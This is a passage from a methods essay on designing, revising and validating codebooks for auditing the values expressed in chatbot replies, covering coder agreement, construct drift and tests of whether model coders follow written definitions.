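Schwartz's values form a circular continuum, so coders can be expected to confuse neighbouring values more often than distant ones. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, confusions between neighbouring values made up 50.9 percent of the errors, compared with the 24.4 percent expected from the models' labelling habits. But two badly written codebook entries for neighbouring values will also overlap, so the closeness of the values does not rule out a fault in the draft.

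A small experiment can separate the two causes. Someone who knows the theory first writes down how the two codes differ. If the two don't differ in the theory, as with two codes for the same value, the draft is at fault and the experiment can stop. For conformity and tradition, the difference is whether the user should defer to particular people or to a custom. The researcher then writes, say, 20 short replies that clearly appeal to one or the other. One group of coders sorts them using the machine-drafted entries, and another group uses definitions taken directly from Schwartz.

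| With the machine draft | With Schwartz's definitions | Likely cause of the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Coders separate the clear replies | Coders separate them | The disputed replies in the audit mix the two values or leave the reason unstated |
| Coders confuse the clear replies | Coders separate them | Bad drafting |
| Coders confuse the clear replies | Coders confuse them | The distinction is too subtle for these coders, or the replies are not as clear as intended |

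If coders sort 12 of the 20 correctly using the machine draft and 19 using Schwartz's definitions, the researcher should rewrite the draft. If both groups sort 19 correctly but coders still disagree about the audit's real replies, better definitions will probably not help much.

Another useful check is whether the distinction matters. Schwartz (2012) found that each of the 19 values correlates uniquely with variables outside the theory. In *ValuesML*, a model trained on the corpus scored the manifestos of different kinds of parties. Conservative parties expressed tradition most strongly, while nationalist and radical right-wing parties expressed conformity most strongly. Merging the two codes would have hidden that difference. The theory also predicts a difference between them. According to i2Insights' *Understanding values*, tradition is on the outer edge of the circle because it conflicts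 more strongly than conformity with the opposing values.

### How well people agree about values

Annotators still disagree a lot even when the definitions are good. Kiesel and colleagues had three crowdworkers read each of 5,270 arguments and decide whether each of the 54 values could justify it. The *ValuesML* annotators were specialists who studied a written guide, practised with flashcards, coded a trial speech and met regularly to discuss hard cases. Chetvergov and colleagues gave their annotators a short introduction to the theory and a reference guide, and required them to assign one value to each text.

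Two other studies are useful for comparison. In *Whose Values?* (2025), raters judged which values social media posts expressed. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two people marked values in 240 texts written by GPT-4o.

| Texts | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on public issues | Yes or no for each of 54 values | Alpha 0.49 |
| News and manifestos | Label passages with 19 values | Alpha 0.49 |
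| News and manifestos | The same labels, combined into ten values | Alpha 0.55 |
| Short Russian texts | Choose one of ten values | Kappa 0.58 |
| Social media posts | Rate 19 values | Rank correlation 0.20 |
| Texts by GPT-4o | Mark each value as present or absent | Kappa 0.81 |

The *ValuesML* figures are probably the best indication of how consistently trained people can label values, but they leave out cases where one annotator saw a value in a passage and the other saw none. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared labels only where two annotators had marked passages that shared at least half their words. Agreement on the ten values ranged from 0.37 for the German texts to 0.70 for the Greek ones, even though every group used the same guide. Training and expertise help only modestly; in earlier work that Scharfbillig and colleagues cite, experts' alpha was about 0.10 higher than that of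 non-experts.

Coders' own values may explain some of the disagreement. In *Whose Values?*, raters' own values predicted how they labelled posts for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and stimulation. Among the *ValuesML* annotators, such associations were weak and unsystematic, possibly because of their training.

The kappa of 0.81 comes from texts written by GPT-4o, the material most similar to what a value audit examines. GPT-4o may state values more plainly than journalists do. If so, auditors of chatbot replies could expect better agreement than the *ValuesML* teams reached. But only two people coded this sample, and all the texts came from one model.

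Raw percent agreement would be a misleading standard. In *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators judged whether particular values, rights and duties were relevant to everyday situations. Pairs of annotators agreed 90 percent of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.073 because nearly all the answers were the same.

None of these results can serve as a pass mark, because the studies differ in their texts, tasks and measures. But they show that it would be unfair to require an alpha of 0.80 from a machine-drafted codebook of ten values. The *ValuesML* codebook would fail that requirement too. The fair standard is the alpha that similar coders reach with an expert-built codebook on the same replies. If that alpha is 0.55, a machine draft that reaches 0.53 is about as reliable, while one that reaches 0.35 probably needs revision.

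### Repairs and their costs

Merging two codes is the easiest fix, and usually the right one for near-synonyms. In the example of 100 replies, merging conformity and tradition raises alpha from 0.70 to 1.00, because the coders disagreed only about which of the two applied. The audit can then report only that 60 percent of replies recommend deference. Even if the coders are right wherever they agree, conformity could account for 20 to 40 of the replies.

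Merging two codes that coders confuse removes those disagreements by definition, so the perfect alpha is not evidence that the merged code is better. Researchers who merge codes should keep the original codes in their data so that they can reverse the decision.

If the problem is in the draft, a boundary rule can keep both codes. Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues separate several neighbouring values by asking whom the value concerns. For example, they code care for family and friends as benevolence and care for people in general as universalism. For conformity and tradition, coders could ask whether the reason for the advice would disappear if the parents changed their minds. The code is conformity if it would, and tradition if the reason is a custom that would remain. This follows Schwartz's theory, in which conformity responds to current expectations, which can change, and tradition to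 expectations fixed in the past.

If the rule settled 16 of the 20 disputed replies, assigning half to each value, alpha would rise to 0.94. But it would require extra training, slow down coding, and lead to arbitrary decisions about replies that appeal to both values. For example, a chatbot might write, "Your father would be heartbroken to see the shop his grandfather founded close." If coders must choose one code for this reply, they leave its appeal to the other value unrecorded.

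Coders can apply two overlapping categories to the same text if they may assign several codes. The *ValuesML* guide allows two values when neither is dominant. In one of its examples, a sentence calls the traditional way of producing honey better for the environment. Protection of nature is the main value, but tradition is also defensible, so under the guide, the person who settles disagreements keeps both.

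In the constructed case, if both coders gave both codes to all 20 disputed replies, each value would have a share of 40 percent and an alpha of 1.00. But coders may differ in how readily they add a second code. If one coder used both codes for those replies and the other chose only one, alpha for each value would be 0.78, and the first coder would report a share of 40 percent for each value while the second would report 30 percent. The codebook therefore needs a rule for when a second code applies. Kiesel and colleagues told annotators that one to five values were typical, but still had to trim the lists for 48 arguments that had more than ten.

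A model coder may also need all the codes in one prompt. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini labelled moral content more accurately when a single prompt covered every category than when each category had its own. For the authority category in Reddit comments, F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43.

The last option is to code at a higher level of the theory. Schwartz groups security, conformity and tradition under conservation, so a coder who can't tell conformity from tradition can still record conservation. But an audit at that level would give the same code to advice to obey a father and advice to buy insurance.

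The gain in agreement can also be small. Combining 19 values into ten raised alpha in *ValuesML* by only 0.06. When Chetvergov and colleagues combined ten values into four groups, the models' accuracy rose from 68 to 82 percent, but more than half of the original errors remained because they confused values in different groups. Very broad codes may also fail to distinguish between texts. Kiesel and colleagues had two labels at their broadest level, personal focus and social focus, and most arguments received both.

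Auditors can avoid much of this loss by coding the narrower values and combining them afterwards. In *Taking a SEAT* (2025), a study of how individual annotators interpret values, the annotators used 54 labels, which the researchers grouped into 20 for analysis. An audit that codes all ten values can likewise report conservation as a whole, and conformity and tradition separately where coders agree well enough.

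## Revising the codebook without changing its construct

When coders disagree over a rule, the researchers look for wording that both sides will apply in the same way. The boundary rule for conformity and tradition comes from Schwartz's theory, but other rewrites do not, and the wording coders agree on most easily may describe something other than the value.

### The revision cycle

Revision usually starts with a pilot, in which two or more coders independently apply the draft to 50 or 100 texts. They read the texts they disagreed on, work out why, and rewrite the entries at fault. They then code a fresh sample with the new version and repeat these steps if the results are still poor. Once the codebook works well enough, the researchers freeze the wording and use it to code the full collection, including the pilot texts.

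*SciEval* (2026), a study of school science lessons, followed this cycle. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.227 in the first round to 0.724 in the second, after two meetings in which a senior researcher helped the coders settle their disagreements. During the full coding, two coders independently coded the same 24 lessons, and their kappa was 0.858.

The hardest step is deciding which disagreements justify a rewrite. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) compare a model coder's output with expert labels, find the codes the model most often confuses, and read five to ten of the affected texts for each confusion. The model may have ignored a clear rule, or the expert label may be wrong. Resolving some disagreements would require a new criterion that the concept's definition does not contain. Tai and Li rewrite an entry only if its wording is incomplete or contradictory and the same faulty clause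 explains the disagreements in most of the texts they read.

Tai and Li revised the Pakistan codebook that Halterman and Keith used. Its definition of assassination requires deliberate targeting, but the clarification told coders to apply the code whenever a body was found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. Tai and Li added the targeting condition to the clarification to match the definition. They left another weak code unchanged because experts had given different labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses, and no rewording could match them all.

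A rewrite that helps one model coder can hurt another. When Tai and Li revised a codebook for politicians' statements about European summits, a change based on the errors of Google's Gemma raised Gemma's F1 for one code by 0.044 but lowered that of Meta's Llama by 0.029. Researchers therefore need to test each revision on the model that will do the coding, especially since models sometimes fail to apply revised definitions. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing a criterion reversed the verdict in fewer than a third of cases.

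Researchers also need a criterion for when to stop revising. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several coders, to decide this. But kappa can rise either because a revision made a coding rule clearer or because it replaced it with a different rule.

### Why the final test needs new texts

Suppose coders dispute 12 of 50 pilot replies, and the researchers write a rule to settle each one. If the same coders recode the same replies, they will agree on nearly all of them, because they remember the decisions and the rules fit those replies. A new batch of 50 will raise problems nobody has discussed.

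Tai and Li used 573 news reports to diagnose problems in the Pakistan codebook, then tested the revisions on 1,045 others. F1 for the leftover category, "other", rose by 0.17 on the first set but by 0.11 on the second. For riots, the gains were 0.09 and 0.05, so between a third and a half of the improvement in each category did not carry over to new reports.

Test texts also lose their value if researchers keep consulting them. Tai and Li chose their list of revisions before testing and did not let the test results change the wording. A team that tries ten wordings and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test texts for revision and needs another sample for the final test.

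Even with new texts, a revision can make the task easier by narrowing it. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated part. Alpha rose from 0.018 on the first set of texts to 0.454 on the third, with the sharpest rise after the researchers limited the task to controversial content. The limit may have been sensible, but the later figure is for a narrower task.

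### Where construct drift enters

Construct drift is a systematic shift in a written entry, or in how coders use it, away from the theory's definition. Random mistakes are not drift, because they do not favour any particular kind of reply. Drift also excludes corrections that make an entry fit the theory better and announced changes of concept, such as a switch from ten values to nineteen, although counts made after such a switch are not comparable with earlier ones.

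A codebook can drift from the theory in its first draft, as when a model defines tradition as respect for parents' wishes. Comparing later versions with the first will not reveal this error, because the first version already contains it, so someone has to compare the draft with the theory.

Changes to the construct can also enter between versions of the codebook, particularly if a model rewrites the whole document each time. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make a complex edit to a document and then reverse it, so that a perfect model would restore the original. After 20 edits, three leading models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average. After two edits the damage was only 3 to 6 percent, so a check of a single revision might find little wrong. The damage may be smaller for codebooks,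 which are often shorter than these documents, and for newer models. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes how a model that rewrites its accumulated guidance in full can suddenly reduce it to a short summary. It is safer to have the model propose changes to single clauses and to use software that marks every difference between versions.

Coders can also drift while the codebook's wording stays the same. One researcher told Jeyaganthan, Becker and colleagues (*Co-Refine*, 2026) that her team was set back six months when it discovered late that its definitions had shifted and had to re-examine everything. In *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025), apparent errors by human coders rose modestly over the last fifth of the documents, possibly from drift or fatigue. Coders may also share habits that the codebook does not record. Tai and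 Li report that the trained team behind the summit codebook reached an alpha of 0.78, while independent coders with only the published text reached about 0.43.

The standard check is to have coders recode some items they coded earlier, which tests what Krippendorff calls stability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) found that annotation teams rarely do this. SIM Lab's *Data Collection*, a teaching guide, recommends recoding the same five items at the start of every session and stopping to review the rules if the codes have changed.

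Jeyaganthan and colleagues' software automates a similar check. It converts passages into vectors and measures how far the five newest passages under a code are from the five oldest. This check is easy to run, but it could also flag a change when coders move from family advice to work advice, even if they still apply the code in the same way. The software also has a model rewrite each code's definition from the passages the researcher has coded, and uses the new definition in later checks. This suits codes drawn from data, but if a code is drawn from theory, it could write a coder's repeated mistakes into the definition used to check later coding.

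Fixed items also help separate a change in the judges from a change in what they judge. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Both rounds included the same idea written by people. The researchers' ratings of it were only moderately consistent (reliability 0.59 out of 1). Between rounds, the team tuned its idea-selection system to the first ratings. The second batch of AI ideas seemed better, but the gain disappeared after the team adjusted for each person's change in rating the repeated idea. That change averaged 0.44 points out of ten and was not statistically significant, so the study provides stronger evidence that individual judgements vary than that researchers became more generous.

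A model coder's scores can shift when a provider replaces the model or a colleague edits the prompt, even though the model does not tire. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates both changes, in one case by telling the model to choose the lower score whenever two seem plausible. The scoring criteria stay the same, so a log of codebook changes would not show the shift, but recoding a fixed set of items could.

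### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software developers use a tool for writing and testing grading criteria. As the developers graded lists of people, companies and other entities that a model had extracted from tweets, they changed their minds about what they were looking for. The researchers called this "criteria drift".

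Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot fully settle their criteria before they see outputs. This is convincing when the standard is what the user wants, because a practitioner who relaxes a rule may have discovered her real preference. In a value audit, however, the standard comes from the theory. The change from "all" to "most" also moved the criterion towards what the model was already doing. An auditor who relaxed the criterion for self-direction in the same way would be adjusting the measure to fit the chatbot's outputs.

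*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a tool that derives scoring rules from the outputs by looking for what outputs with the same score share and what separates them from the rest. *RubricCraft* (2026) keeps the model judge fixed and looks for faults in the written criteria. Tai and Li also use errors to find faults in the wording, but they reject any repair that the concept's definition does not support. Auditors can do the same by using chatbot replies to find possible examples and exclusion rules, while taking the definition only from the theory.

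### A code that gains agreement and loses its meaning

Rewriting coding rules to raise agreement can change a study's results. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), coders judged whether a chatbot had revised its answer on principle or had capitulated to the user. Their agreement was below the researchers' threshold of 0.7. The researchers then required a supporting quotation for every "principled" code and told coders to choose "capitulation" when in doubt. Kappa rose to 0.74 for one model and 0.72 for the other. The researchers acknowledge that the new rules are stricter about principled changes, and call their repair rates upper bounds. The rules seem more likely to make them lower bounds, because doubtful cases no longer count as principled.

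A hypothetical example shows how several such steps can add up. Two coders apply four successive rules for self-direction, each to a new sample of 100 advice replies. After each round, they also code the same reference sample of 50 replies and settle their disagreements by discussion. Experts had already coded this reference sample using Schwartz's definition.

| Version | Rule | Disputed replies, of 100 | Alpha | Matches with experts, of 50 |
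|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reply supports independent choice. | 19 | 0.61 | 42 |
| 2 | The reply helps the user choose between courses of action. | 15 | 0.69 | 41 |
| 3 | The reply sets out courses of action and leaves the choice to the user. | 12 | 0.75 | 38 |
| 4 | The reply offers a list of options. | 8 | 0.84 | 34 |

The code has gone from unusable to reliable by the customary thresholds. Neither this improvement nor the share of replies coded as self-direction shows that the coders now agree less with the experts. The experts marked 20 of the 50 replies in the reference sample. With version 1, the coders find 16 of those 20 and wrongly add four others. With version 4, they find 12 and wrongly add eight, so the share is 40 percent with both versions.

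One of the wrongly added replies goes to the employee who dislikes the report template: "You could use it as it is, use it with a covering note, or ask your manager which sections matter most." All three options comply with the manager. One of the missed replies advises the would-be carpenter to spend a month in a workshop and work out what she wants. It no longer fits the code because it contains no list, even though the original entry used it as the positive example. Checking each new rule against the entry's examples would have exposed the problem within minutes.

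Fifty replies are enough to detect a large change but not a small one. The drop from 42 matches to 41 could easily be chance. But suppose that, between versions 1 and 4, ten replies go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. Researchers should therefore compare each version with the first as well as with the one before it, or they may dismiss every small loss as chance.

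The reference sample works only if its codes stay based on the theory. If the experts recoded it with version 4, the number of matches would probably rise and hide the drift. The people revising the codebook should see the number of matches but not the replies, and should keep a separate set of replies for the final test. Human coders will remember earlier replies, so each version needs new coders or a model coder that starts afresh.

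A change log can stop the drift earlier. *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, a methods guide, recommends an audit trail for changes to a codebook. Tai and Li record the old and new wording, the reason for each change, the error it is meant to fix and its expected effect. In a value audit, the log also needs a column for the words in the theory that support each change (here, independent thought and action through choosing, creating and exploring).

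| Change | Reason given | Support in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Coders disagree about what counts as support | Covers choosing, but not creating or exploring |
| 2 to 3 | Coders disagree about how much help is enough | Weak: a reply can leave the choice to the user without valuing independence |
| 3 to 4 | Lists are easy to spot | None |

The last row should be reason enough to reject version 4 before anyone codes with it. If coders cannot agree on what "supports" means, a better revision would have them apply the code when the reply treats the user's own judgement as a reason for acting. This rule may raise alpha less than one about lists, but it follows from "independent thought". Changes in coders' habits will not show up in the log, so the reference sample is still necessary.

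### Using disagreement between models to direct experts

Experts can't read every reply, so they must choose which to examine. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between models can guide that choice. Two education experts had spent six months developing a codebook of 29 tutoring moves for mathematics lessons. The researchers had six models from different companies apply its earliest version to 6,595 tutor utterances.

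They measured disagreement on each utterance with vote entropy:

D = −Σ p log₂ p ÷ log₂ n

p is the share of models that chose a given code, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models choose the same code and 1 if they choose six different ones. It is 0.39 if they split evenly between two codes and 0.61 if they split evenly among three. A code's overall score is the average D of the utterances where at least one model chose it, weighted by how many models did.

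The researchers ranked the codes by this score and selected 12 for each kind of expert review, four each from the high, middle and low parts of the ranking. The experts edited a model's proposed rewrites, answered its questions about the codes, or labelled disputed utterances and gave their reasons. When labelling, they saw neither the models' choices nor the code that had led to an utterance's selection. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then used their answers or labels to revise the codebook.

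The six models applied each version to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had labelled. The table shows the accuracy of the models' combined labels and the F1 score for the ten codes with the most disagreement.

| Codebook version | Accuracy (%) | F1, most disputed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' initial version | 53.4 | 0.295 |
| Model rewrites every entry alone | 53.1 | 0.323 |
| Experts edit 12 rewrites; other entries unchanged | 52.0 | 0.263 |
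| Experts edit 12 rewrites; model rewrites the others | 53.7 | 0.346 |
| Experts' answers and the disputed cases | 55.2 | 0.356 |
| Experts' answers only | 56.2 | 0.391 |
| Experts' answers and a summary of recurring ambiguities | 58.0 | 0.432 |
| The same, with related codes also revised | 60.5 | 0.526 |
| Experts label and explain disputed cases | **64.9** | **0.568** |
| Experts' final version, after six months | 57.8 | 0.429 |

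Each expert spent about 2.8 hours labelling 60 utterances and explaining the labels, which raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Editing the model's rewrites took less than an hour but barely improved accuracy. A model rewriting without guidance has to guess which side of a boundary the experts would choose, and its finished wording may make a wrong guess hard to notice.

The comparison with six months of work is weaker than it looks because the experts gave this feedback after those six months, when they already knew the data and the difficult distinctions. They also labelled the disputed cases last, after practising with the other two methods. They did not revisit settled labels as their codebook changed, so some labels in the test may reflect older rules and count against the final version. The study covers only one project with two experts.

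Accuracy against expert labels is still a better target than agreement between models, because accuracy would have fallen in the self-direction example. But He and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten entries stayed faithful to the research behind the tutoring codes. A value audit would need that check in addition to the accuracy measure.

Disagreement between models is an imperfect guide to their errors. He and colleagues found that accuracy fell as independent votes diverged. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two model coders debate their conflicting codes, and found that intense, unresolved debates were associated with higher accuracy. The studies measure different things, since a vote records a first judgement and a debate can bring out new reasons. Agreement can also hide errors. If all six models wrongly code deference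 to parents as tradition, vote entropy is zero and the reply never reaches an expert. Auditors should therefore send experts some randomly chosen replies as well as the disputed ones.

### A codebook that a model maintained alone

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, tried leaving the whole cycle to a model. They were studying 1,500 short survey answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. The model read the answers in sequence and used software tools to maintain its own codebook. Its codes were useful and coherent at first, but they became too broad or redundant as the number of answers grew, and the model rarely corrected them.

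The researchers base their warning about this decay on practice and report no measurements of it. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) describes a similar pattern when people repeatedly ask a model to improve its work without specific guidance. The model reaches a plausible answer, drifts away from it and eventually gets stuck, for example by repeating the same ideas.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale then adapted ValueCompass, an existing set of codes based on Schwartz's theory. They added codes for wanting AI to simulate a human and for wanting a relationship with it. They extended the code for pleasure to include humour, and the code for being influential to include biased AI and AI that influences its users. They also refocused "social order" on AI guardrails, the restrictions on what a model will say or do.

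The researchers state these changes openly, and the changes fit the survey but limit comparisons with other work. In Schwartz's theory, social order concerns the stability of society. Of the 162 answers given the adapted code, 38 opposed it, often because the respondents saw guardrails as censorship. This doesn't show that they place little value on a stable society.

One person and a model each coded all the answers, and a second person independently coded a tenth of them. On that tenth, the average Cohen's kappa across codes was 0.49 between the two people and 0.55 between person and model. Across all the answers, it was 0.51 between the first person and the model. The model assigned codes more freely, so its counts were higher.

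These figures do not show that the model matched a person better than another person would. The first annotator saw the model's codes before doing the full coding, and noticed that this made her more alert to the code "obedient". Part of the 0.55 may therefore reflect the model's influence on her. The second annotator never saw the model's codes, so the researchers consider the 0.49 a cleaner check. In a value audit, people should finish coding the reference sample before they see any of the model's codes.

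## Checking that a model coder follows the definitions

Even if a codebook stays true to its theory through every revision, the measure can be invalid because the model coder may not follow the definitions. In Schwartz's theory, security means the safety and stability of oneself, one's relationships and society. A chatbot that advises the would-be carpenter to wait until things are calmer at home is therefore expressing security, even though it doesn't use the word. If it writes "It takes a secure person to disagree with a manager, so trust your own judgement", it is recommending self-direction. A model coder that relies on the everyday associations of "security" could miss the first example and wrongly code the second as security.

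To check whether a model coder is applying a term's theoretical meaning instead of its everyday one, researchers change the codebook in controlled ways and see whether the codes change as they should. Repeating the run would not expose the mistake, since a model can make the same one every time. Comparing its codes with experts' codes may not expose it either, because the two meanings lead to the same code for most replies.

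### Seven tests on political science codebooks

Halterman and Keith collected codebooks for political violence in Pakistan (12 categories), protests in the United States (8) and statements in party manifestos (142). They designed seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook and ran them on the Pakistan codebook.

Four of the tests need no expert labels. They check whether the model returns only labels from the codebook, whether it can label a definition copied verbatim from it, whether it can do the same for the codebook's examples, and whether its codes stay the same when the categories appear in a different order. Changing the order affected all four models. Three of them did well on the other three tests, but the fourth, OLMo-7B, did so badly that the researchers dropped it.

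The other three tests use expert-coded texts. In one, the researchers added a rule that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. They tested the model with and without each addition. To pass, it has to answer correctly in all four combinations, withholding the label only when both additions are present. In the other two tests, they replaced the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, or shuffled the names so that each had another category's definition. The two models they tested, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly on the elephant test and got worse when the names changed.

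Mistral-7B's ordinary mistakes fit this pattern. It labelled a statement supporting education funding as welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It labelled an article as a rally because the word "rally" was in the first sentence, although the event met the definition of a demonstration. In one comparison, it did better when given only the category names than when given both names and definitions.

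These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Halterman and Keith expected newer models to exceed the accuracy they reported and presented the tests as their lasting contribution.

### How F1 measures accuracy

Most of the later studies report F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's uses of a code that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct cases that the model finds):

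F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose experts find security in 40 replies. The model marks it in 50 replies, including 30 of those 40. Precision is 0.60 (30/50), recall is 0.75 (30/40), and F1 is 0.67. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare value counts as much as a common one. Weighted F1 gives common categories more weight.

F1 does not show how the model chose its codes. The 30 correct replies count the same whether the model applied the definition or guessed from the word "security".

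### Better codebooks and unstable codes

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested whether a more detailed codebook makes models more accurate and whether the models follow it. Their 15 categories describe what one political actor does to another, and similar wording can need different codes. For example, announcing a hunger strike is coded as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding.

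They gave four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three versions of the codebook. One had only the category names, one added short definitions, and the enriched one also had examples and rules for difficult cases. Under one such rule, peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, not military mobilisation. The table shows averages over the four models. Macro-F1 was calculated on 1,033 examples and the other columns on a subset of 312. The renaming tests use weighted F1.

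| Codebook | Macro-F1 | Codes changed by reversing the entries | F1 with neutral names | F1 with swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 0.457 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Short definitions | 0.574 | 25.5% | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Enriched | 0.633 | 21.2% | 0.519 | 0.081 |

The definitions and rules clearly helped, mostly with fine distinctions. When the researchers grouped the models' answers into just cooperation and conflict, macro-F1 rose only from 0.893 with category names alone to 0.914 with the enriched codebook. Rules may similarly help a value audit more in telling conformity from tradition than in telling power from universalism. But the rules did not improve the models' coding as much as they could have. An earlier system that applied the same coding scheme through hand-written statements and a decision tree scored 0.824.

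With the enriched codebook, reversing the order of the entries changed about a fifth of the codes, though it should have changed none, because every name kept its definition. Accuracy barely moved, from 0.619 to 0.625, because gains on some texts offset losses on others. In a value audit, the share of replies marked as expressing security could likewise stay the same while the model marks different replies. The models always chose the most probable output, so repeating the run with the original order would have shown almost none of this instability.

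The renaming results are harder to interpret because He and colleagues left some original names in the prompts. In the swap test, the protest definition was labeled MOBILIZE, but the instructions still gave PROTEST as the code for a protest that makes a request. A model that answered PROTEST may have relied on the word's usual meaning or followed the instructions. The researchers acknowledge that these tests do not isolate the effect of familiar names. The enriched instructions also mentioned more of the original names than the short version did, which may be why the enriched codebook scored lower with neutral names.

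### Larger models, training and examples

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the swap test on Halterman and Keith's three datasets. They counted how often a model followed the new definition and how often it kept the original label. Mistral-7B coded 1,000 texts per dataset under ten swaps, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B coded 200 under one swap.

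| Dataset | Mistral-7B: new definition | Mistral-7B: original label | Llama-3.3-70B: new definition | Llama-3.3-70B: original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% | 24.5% | 57.0% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The remaining answers matched neither, including two-thirds of Mistral-7B's answers on violence in Pakistan. Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions more often on two of the datasets but never on the manifestos, so a larger model does not necessarily follow definitions better.

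Another of their experiments isolates the effect of names better than He and colleagues' test does. They swapped "protest" and "rally" in the codebook but gave Mistral-7B coded examples that still used the old labels. Its F1 against the new definitions was 0.22, and rose to 0.48 when neutral identifiers replaced the names, so the familiar names had made the model less likely to follow the definitions. The effect depends on the words, since the gain was only 0.03 for a swap of "assassination" and "terrorism".

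Training a model on expert-coded texts can greatly improve its accuracy. In Halterman and Keith's study, it raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the Pakistan data from 0.53 to 0.82. But when Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each of the three datasets, all six trained versions kept the original label more often in the swap test than before training, and only one became reliably better at following the new definitions. Training on old codes could therefore make it harder for auditors to introduce a revised definition.

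Coded examples in the prompt also had a strong effect. When every definition had a new label but the examples kept the old ones, Mistral-7B's average F1 against the new definitions was at most 0.03 on each dataset. Relabelling the examples to match raised it to between 0.49 and 0.70. Auditors who revise a value codebook should therefore recode its examples at the same time.

None of these studies ran a swap test on a leading model of 2026. Newer models may do much better, but auditors need to test the model they plan to use.

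### Tests for a value codebook

The table adapts these tests to a codebook for the ten values. The last test uses a rule that matters to the audit instead of the elephant.

| Test | Procedure | What a failure implies |
|---|---|---|
| Recode the codebook | Remove the labels from the definitions and examples and have the model code them | The model cannot match a text to an entry it has in front of it, or the entry is unclear |
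| Shuffle the entries | Code the same replies with the entries in the original, reversed and random order | The codes depend partly on an entry's position |
| Use neutral codes | Replace the value names with V01 to V10 everywhere in the prompt | The model relied partly on the names |
| Swap definitions | Give each of two values the other's definition and rules | The familiar meaning of the name outweighs the definition |
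| Remove a rule | Code the same replies with and without one exclusion rule | The model is ignoring the rule |

Recoding the codebook is cheap and should come first, but a good result means little because the model only has to match identical text.

Auditors need a baseline for the shuffle test. If repeating the same prompt changes 6 percent of codes and reversing the entries changes 20 percent, the order probably accounts for most of the difference. Auditors can reduce the effect of order by coding each reply under several orders and keeping the majority code.

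To replace value names with neutral codes, auditors have to search the whole prompt, because an entry can name other values. The self-direction entry mentions stimulation, achievement and universalism in its exclusion rule and conformity in its negative example. Tai and Li calculate the change in F1 separately for each category, which would show whether "security" causes more problems than, say, "hedonism". A small change is only weak evidence that the model follows the definitions, because the model may recognise Schwartz's well-known values without their names.

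Removing a rule is the closest of these tests to the audit itself. In the constructed audit of 200 replies, a rule excluding courtesies such as "it's your call" lowers the number coded as self-direction from 90 to 60. If the model coder codes 88 replies as self-direction without the rule and 85 with it, it is largely ignoring the rule. The auditors would then report self-direction in about 43 percent of replies instead of 30 percent.

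### Swapping security and self-direction

Suppose the auditors choose 40 replies that experts find easy to code, 20 expressing only self-direction and 20 expressing only security. They then swap the codebook entries for the two values, including the rules and examples.

| Label | Definition after the swap |
|---|---|
| SECURITY | The reply treats the user's independent thought or action (choosing, creating, exploring) as a goal worth pursuing. |
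| SELF-DIRECTION | The reply treats the safety or stability of the user, the user's relationships or society as a goal worth pursuing. |

One reply advises the would-be carpenter to spend a month in a workshop and work out what she wants. Under the swapped codebook, the correct code for this reply is SECURITY. A model that outputs SELF-DIRECTION is using the usual meaning of the name instead of the codebook's definition.

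With the normal codebook, the model codes 36 of the 40 replies correctly. After the definitions are swapped, it follows the new definitions for 9 replies, keeps the original labels for 27 and gives some other answer for 4. Its 90 percent accuracy with the normal codebook is therefore poor evidence that it was using the definitions.

If the model gets 35 of the 40 right with the neutral codes V01 and V02, it can apply the definitions when the names do not interfere, so the auditors can run the audit with neutral codes and restore the names afterwards. If it gets only 22 right, they need a different model or better examples.

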